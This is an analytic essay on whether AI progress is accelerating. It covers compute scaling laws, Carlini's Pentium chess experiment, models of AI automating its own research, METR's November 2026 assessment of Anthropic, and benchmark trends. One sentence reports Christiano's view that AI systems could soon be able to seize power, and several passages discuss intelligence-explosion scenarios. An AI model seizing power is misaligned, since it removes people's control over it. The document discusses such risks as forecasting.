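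Fogelson and colleagues connect the length of task a model can finish to the scaling laws. When errors are rare, the error rate on a task is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, and the length is roughly one divided by the error rate per step. Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the length. Each halving takes 49 to 88 times the compute, so one doubling of compute increases the length by 11% to 13%.

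These are steeply diminishing returns to compute. But if compute doubles at regular intervals, task length also grows exponentially, with a longer doubling time than compute, and so follows the chessboard pattern. For a long time, models can finish only trivial tasks, and then the length grows by more each year than the year before.

### Chess on a thirty-year-old computer

Chess has the longest record of how computing power affects performance. Programs look ahead by examining possible moves and replies, and each extra move by either side, called a ply, multiplies the number of positions. With ten options per ply, looking four plies ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who found that one more ply added about 200 rating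 points. If each ply adds a fixed number of points and multiplies the computation by a fixed factor, the rating grows with the logarithm of computing power.

That agrees with the 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, that Thompson and colleagues found in the historical record. The two figures match if each ply multiplies the work by about 6.7, which is realistic for a program that skips unpromising moves. Thompson and colleagues found similar relationships in other areas, where a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, a third of a degree less error in three-day temperature forecasts, and 6.7 more points out of 100 in predicting protein shapes.

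The table applies the chess figure to a program that starts level with a fixed opponent. It ignores draws.

| Computing power | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

For each tenfold increase in computing power, the rating rises by a constant amount, the odds quadruple, and the expected score rises by less each time. Someone could cite the expected scores in the last column to argue that chess programs had stalled, or the odds in the third column to argue that they were improving exponentially.

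The historical record mixes the effects of hardware and software. *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) separates them by experiment. Carlini bought a 200 MHz Pentium Pro computer with 64 megabytes of memory, an ordinary workstation in 1996, and used language models to rewrite Stockfish, the best current chess program, to run on it.

At 30 seconds per move, the old machine played at a rating of about 3,180, with a margin of error of 80 points either way. Carlini extended the trend from shorter times to estimate a rating of about 3,300 at the speed of a championship game. The margin of error makes that estimate uncertain, but even the 30-second rating is far above that of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997, who was rated just under 2,800.

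Carlini also tested faster hardware and better programming separately, starting with Crafty, a strong program from 1996. At one second per move, Crafty had a rating of 1,999 on the Pentium. Moving it to a modern processor raised its rating to 2,614, while keeping it on the Pentium and adding thirty years of better methods raised its rating to 2,718. By his accounting, better programming accounted for 720 of the 1,335 points that chess programs on desktop computers gained over the period, or 54%. In a 100-game match, a modern program on the Pentium won 78 games and lost five against the 1996 program on modern hardware.

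Some of the better methods depended on modern hardware, though. Today's programs judge positions with small neural networks that developers trained on huge numbers of positions, and Stockfish's developers have used volunteers' computers to play billions of test games. The Pentium can run the resulting programs, but nobody could have done the training and testing on a machine like it in 1996.

### Better algorithms

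Language models have improved in a similar way. With efficiency tripling each year, reaching the same ability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar abilities and finds a range of two to 400 times, with a median of about ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its estimate in the title, but it measures how much less computing power developers need to match what another model has already done, which they can often do by training on the stronger model's answers. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and estimated about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

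One example from that review shows why the range is so wide. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. A more informative comparison covers a longer period. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, which suggests an improvement of two to five times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay to reach a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms.

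Ord argued that algorithmic progress doesn't change the basic problem. If each halving of the loss takes a million times the compute, cutting the compute needed to a third every year lowers the starting point, but the next halving still takes a million times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some evidence against this. Its experiments compare the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute in a run of 10^15 operations and about a twenty-sixth in a run of 3 × 10^16. Because its advantage grew with scale, the Transformer also reduced the multiple of compute needed for each later improvement.

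That result makes it harder to count compute and algorithms separately. The paper estimates that the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) at the compute levels of 2023. In small runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of new algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the gain from Moore's law over the same period. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from the Transformer's growing advantage as developers use more compute, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks that better training data explains much of the remaining gain in efficiency.

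The table shows what these rates imply for the reducible loss. Each range reflects the two sets of constants for Hoffmann's formula.

| Source of growth | Effective compute, growth per year | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth in training compute | 5-fold | 29 to 33 months |
| The same, with threefold better algorithms | 15-fold | 17 to 20 months |
| The same, with tenfold better algorithms | 50-fold | 12 to 14 months |

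Fogelson and colleagues' reasoning implies that the length of task models can finish should double in the same time. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks models could finish with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months, faster than even the fastest row predicts. Either the link from loss to long tasks is wrong, or developers improved their models in ways that text-prediction loss doesn't measure.

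### Practice and longer thinking

Two ways of using more computing power became important from 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before replying, which uses more compute each time someone asks a question.

Early reasoning training took little computing power for what it achieved. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have improved them. In Sinha and colleagues' adding-up task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six steps when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, managed more than 100.

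When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published graphs of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line with both more reinforcement learning and longer thinking. As Ord pointed out, the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each gain of the same size required several times as much compute as the last.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3, the next model in the series, on visual puzzles that people find easy. The foundation reported that the model solved 75.7% of them at a lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, which roughly halved the failures. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would solve one of these puzzles online for less than $5, and that his ten-year-old child could do it.

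One way to use more compute on a question is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues note that success rises predictably with the number of attempts over a wide range, then levels off. The method works well for a computer program, which a machine can run, or a formal proof. It is much less useful for a business plan, because nobody can easily tell which of a thousand attempts is the good one.

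Chess programs also gain less from each doubling as they think for longer. Carlini's Pentium gained about 79 points per doubling between one and ten seconds per move, and about 45 between ten and thirty seconds, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the gain shrank.

Longer thinking also has to be paid for on each hard question, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. A hundredfold increase in thinking may be worth the money for a single important proof but far too expensive for a billion everyday requests.

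### What more ability is worth

Altman accepted that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources, but he added in *Three Observations* that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Whether this justifies the investment depends on how fast value grows. Let intelligence be I = log₂(C), so that each doubling of compute adds one unit. If each unit doubles the value, value grows in proportion to compute, and the returns to spending are constant. If each unit multiplies value by only 1.5, ten times the compute brings less than four times the value, so value grows exponentially with intelligence but still more slowly than cost. If growth is super-exponential, as Altman claims, the multiplier itself rises with each unit, and value eventually overtakes cost.

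Altman gave no measurements to support the claim, and as the head of a company that was raising money to buy compute, he had an interest in its being true. But Ord thought financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures. One plausible reason is that an agent that needs checking every ten minutes saves its user little time, while a slightly more reliable one that can work alone for a day may replace a hired programmer.

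Historical evidence on research points the other way. Douglas and Verstyuk modelled the output of AI research as computing resources to the power 0.2, multiplied by the number of researchers to the power 0.8. In this model, doubling computing resources without adding researchers raises output by only 15%. They took the exponents from the share of research budgets spent on pay, not from an experiment, and their data come mostly from a time when computers were tools for researchers and couldn't do the research themselves.

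The value of a gain also depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once the model is right nearly every time, this engineer gets almost no benefit from a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest project the model can finish, so every improvement is useful. Fogelson and colleagues suggest watching the revenue that AI systems earn, since developers can keep multiplying their compute only if customers pay for the result. They write that revenue has grown fast enough so far.

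## Whether AI that improves AI makes returns accelerate

On the chessboard, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and the number of grains on one square doesn't affect how quickly the next is filled. AI progress may differ because AI can do some of the work of improving AI. If better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, the doubling time shrinks as the field advances. But improvements may also get harder to find, which lengthens the doubling time. Whether returns accelerate depends on which effect is stronger.

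### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen after that, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers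 doubles each time.

Economists write the same contest as an equation. Let S be the level of AI software, which covers algorithms, training methods and anything else that makes AI better without more hardware. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. If R is the research effort that goes into improving S, then, leaving out a constant,

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β).

- λ lies between 0 and 1. Below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.
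- β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress speeds up and below 1 when it slows down. The ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

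The table applies this to a chessboard on which the first doubling takes one month. It assumes that λ is 1, so no effort is wasted.

| r | First 10 doublings | First 32 doublings | Next 32 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 months | 11 years | about 130 years |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 9 months | 7 days |

A small difference in r has a large effect in the long run. Over the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the three cases aren't very different, so early data would have to be precise to tell them apart. Progress can also be rapid for a while even if r is low. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they think is perhaps similar to the current pace of AI progress from all sources. If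 r is 3 instead, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Kurzweil's basic model has an r of exactly 1, which is why he had to add rising spending on computers to get acceleration.

When r is above 1, the equation predicts hyperbolic growth, in which software becomes infinitely good by a fixed date. At r = 3, that takes about 82 days. The Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that real systems normally run into friction long before such a date, so the growth curve becomes S-shaped. In the equation, r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit lies.

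### What past research implies about r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that research slows down. They compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them, and found that progress per researcher was falling almost everywhere. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

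This shows that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is greater than λ. Chip density doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom's estimate works out at an r of only about 0.3. The same study therefore supports both sides, depending on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the rest of the economy. (An r of 5 didn't make chip progress explode, because better chips didn't turn into more chip engineers.)

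For software, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's comparisons of algorithmic progress with the number of researchers in each field. They added a rougher estimate for algorithms in general, which improved by about 28% a year while the US programming workforce grew by about 7%.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
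| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields, with an uncertainty range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. They then allowed up to a doubling of r for improvements that developers add after the main training run, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture. This gave them a best guess for r of 1 to 4.

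The two upward adjustments are judgements, and a larger problem lowers the estimate. Researchers made this progress while their computers were getting much more powerful, so counting only researchers as the input overstates how productive their research was. Eth and Davidson accepted this objection and lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is near the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

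A large one-off jump in the pace of progress could come first, whatever the value of r. Training a leading model takes so much more computing than running it that the chips used for training can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that once AI could do all the research, the time software takes to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

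### Tasks that hold back the rest

The equation treats research as a single kind of work, which implies that enough AI labour of any quality will speed it up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research includes tasks that an AI can't do, more copies of that AI won't be able to do them.

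In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models projects that need many different tasks. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. For small improvements, the percentage gain in the rate of progress equals the percentage gain in the machines' productivity multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 30% of a laboratory's budget and become 10% more productive, progress speeds up by 3%.

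That share shrinks as the machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, because the laboratory needs to spend relatively more on the people who do everything else. Suppose that AI starts out as cost-effective as people at half of the tasks and becomes infinitely good at them. If the project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, progress at most doubles. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is a tenfold gain. The same limit applies to a program when only part of it can run on parallel chips. With a milder bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), the limits rise to fourfold and a hundredfold. In either case, learning to do the remaining tasks eventually matters more than getting better at the old ones.

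Jones borrowed the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei, who asked in 2024 how much being smarter helps with a given task and how quickly. Jones answers that it helps a lot only when little else the task needs is scarce.

Computing for experiments may be the scarcest resource in AI research. Researchers can quickly propose many new training methods, but they have to run experiments to find out which work. Eth and Davidson suggested several ways to ease this constraint. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. They can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. A large supply of AI labour could plan experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run once the result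 is clear.

These replies are plausible, but they are weaker if the best algorithms show their value only at large scale. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with computing power, so researchers confined to small runs could have underestimated it. If many past gains depended on reaching scales nobody had tried, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would run out of such gains.

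Training time might also limit acceleration, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson thought it would delay acceleration more than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it better.

### Efficiency and capability

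Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, combined the task-based approach with the feedback equation. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because the laboratory then spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

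Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines the outcome. Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. The efficiency estimate comes from earlier studies of algorithmic progress.

| | Central estimate of r | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
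| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli sampled each input at random from its range of uncertainty, both figures were above 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. The chance of sustained acceleration rose from 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would therefore do more to settle the question than better data on all the model's other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

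The 49% covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers, but not the computing they need for experiments and training. If either is a serious bottleneck, the true chance is below 49%. But if the number of chips keeps growing, which it probably will, progress could speed up even if r is somewhat below 1.

### Fifteen months and three months

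*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of whether rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development, models something close to a chessboard with feedback. It measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three more to reach 1.

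If F is capability and C is the computing used for research, the model's equation is

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √C.

The factor 10^F makes research ten times as productive at the end of the scale as at the start, given the same amount of computing. Computing doubles every six months, but because of the square root, its contribution to the pace of research doubles every year. Gan set the constant θ so that going from the start of the scale to the end takes 18 months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

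The next table solves the equation again with each assumption removed, and adjusts θ every time to keep the total at 18 months.

| Research productivity | Computing | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | Doubles every six months | 15.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Rises tenfold | Constant | 13.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Constant | Doubles every six months | 11.2 months | 6.8 months |
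| Constant | Constant | 9 months | 9 months |

Most of the lopsidedness comes from the assumed tenfold rise in research productivity. If productivity only doubled and computing still grew, the halves would take about 12.6 and 5.4 months. Gan described the numbers as a scenario and didn't estimate them from data, so the model shows how sudden the last stretch would feel if research sped up this much, but not whether it will. The midpoint is also a matter of definition, since nobody has measured what half of this scale would look like in an actual AI system.

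### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, investigated whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic and published its results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

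METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

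When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

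*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was very unsure of the figure and thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

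Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the acceleration will continue. METR said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some trust because METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

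The hidden material was sometimes less reassuring than the public version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

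To meet that threshold, actual progress, or the progress the company expects, must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

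### What a doubled pace says about feedback

Cotra also noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. If the pace kept doubling, the next two years' worth would take six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, and the whole endless series would add up to one more year. This is the case of r above 1, with each stage shorter than the last by a constant factor.

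METR's result doesn't establish that factor. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with stages that keep getting shorter, but also with a one-time jump when AI takes over a large block of tasks, after which the pace levels off. Telling these apart requires data from at least one more stage.

Davidson, one of the two authors of the Forethought estimate, drew this distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He broke the feedback into three steps:

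1. Better models supply more research labour. The evidence for this had become much stronger than he expected.
2. More labour produces more research, even if computing doesn't grow to match. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, he argued, but shortages of computing could still appear later.
3. More research produces better models. He thought this step was somewhat stronger too, because some recent progress had come from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made gains easier to find.

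The second step is the weakest, because Anthropic's computing was growing throughout. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more computing for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but computing for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

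software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling the pace of research through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's figure of 80% by that share would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. On this view, AI has sped up research, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would see a smaller speed-up.

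According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, a gain of 15% to 30%. METR's central estimate of a doubled pace is a gain of 100%, more than three times as large.

### The argument in November 2026

The assessment led several people to change their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. He expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought very rapid progress was close enough that AI systems could be able to seize power within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause.

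Ege Erdil, who helped to correct the Chinchilla formula, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel differ mainly about timing, since a 20% chance of something so drastic within about two years is still very high.

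Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Patel about more than the date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, they accept that AI is transformative, that it will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

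That gap matters for the forecasts based on mathematics, because nobody can check whether a research direction is worth two years of a laboratory's time as quickly as a computer can check a proof. METR's central finding also concerns well-specified tasks. If AI becomes superb at those but remains mediocre at choosing what to work on, that choice will hold back the rest of the research, and Jones's limits will apply. Patel's forecast holds only if the progress in mathematics carries over to that kind of judgement, or if AI research needs much less of it than people think.

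## Whether measured progress is speeding up or slowing down

Patel, Christiano and Erdil were forecasting the next few years, but the last few are easier to study because three measures go back far enough to show a change of pace. METR measures the length of tasks AI can finish, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and OpenAI has published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. (Newer tests, such as the Remote Labor Index of paid freelance projects, have too short a record.) All three measures show AI improving in 2026, but only some show it speeding up.

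### How long a task AI can finish

METR's researchers wrote 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and timed professional engineers doing them, usually with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR couldn't get valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

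An AI then attempts each task several times. If a task takes a person time t, and the AI succeeds with probability p, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. That value of t is the AI's time horizon, measured by how long the task takes a person. The AI may finish much sooner.

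GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. That is 6.2 doublings in 32 months, or about one every five months. The doubling time was seven months in METR's first study, which covered 2019 to early 2025. Epoch AI found that horizons in the same data grew 40% faster from October 2024, which would also shorten a seven-month doubling time to five.

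These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. On a logarithmic graph, that error would shift the trend line by 1.2 doublings, or about six months of progress, without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

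METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable AIs. Once an AI solves nearly everything in the set, its 50% point is longer than most of the tasks, so a few results can change it a lot. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from under two hours to more than twenty. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since four timed attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of professional work. METR added its last point to the graph, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

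### One series on three scales

A task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's horizon doubled at regular intervals from 3 minutes to 5 hours, its progress would look steady when measured in doublings but would seem to accelerate when measured in difficulty.

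The next table shows the same thing with made-up numbers. An AI's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year, and each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on any task.

| Year | Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 94% |

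Progress accelerates when measured in hours, with yearly gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It is steady when measured in doublings, and it slows when measured on one-hour tasks, where gains shrink from 17 percentage points to about 5. Anyone can calculate each measure from either of the others, so no experiment could show which is the true rate of progress.

Someone who says that AI is accelerating therefore needs a reason to prefer the unit that shows acceleration. Of the two engineers Fogelson and colleagues describe, the one who hands over long projects would count hours, while the one who checks short pieces of work would count successes.

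### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids dependence on any single set of tasks. It assumes that each model has one general ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's score on the test should then be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, so it can compare two models that took different tests through other models that took both. The index can also keep rising after models score near the maximum on an old test, as long as harder tests replace it. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

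Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. For models that don't reason before answering, the rate was 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5, the last in that series, scored about 138, below the 143 that the reasoning model o1 had already reached.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Extrapolating the trend to that week gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. In mid-August, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, by then two points below the trend. Someone using the index could therefore have reported a slowdown in August and a speed-up in November.

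Over longer periods, the index rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, which suggests some acceleration within the reasoning era. But if Fable 5.2 had scored 168, the second rate would have been 14, so the difference depends on the last few months.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best score grew 90% faster from April 2024. That was five months before the first reasoning model came out, but a handful of record-setting models can't date a change in the trend precisely. For an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared how well straight and bent trend lines predicted results left out of the fit on four measures. Progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. Models get only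 five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these.

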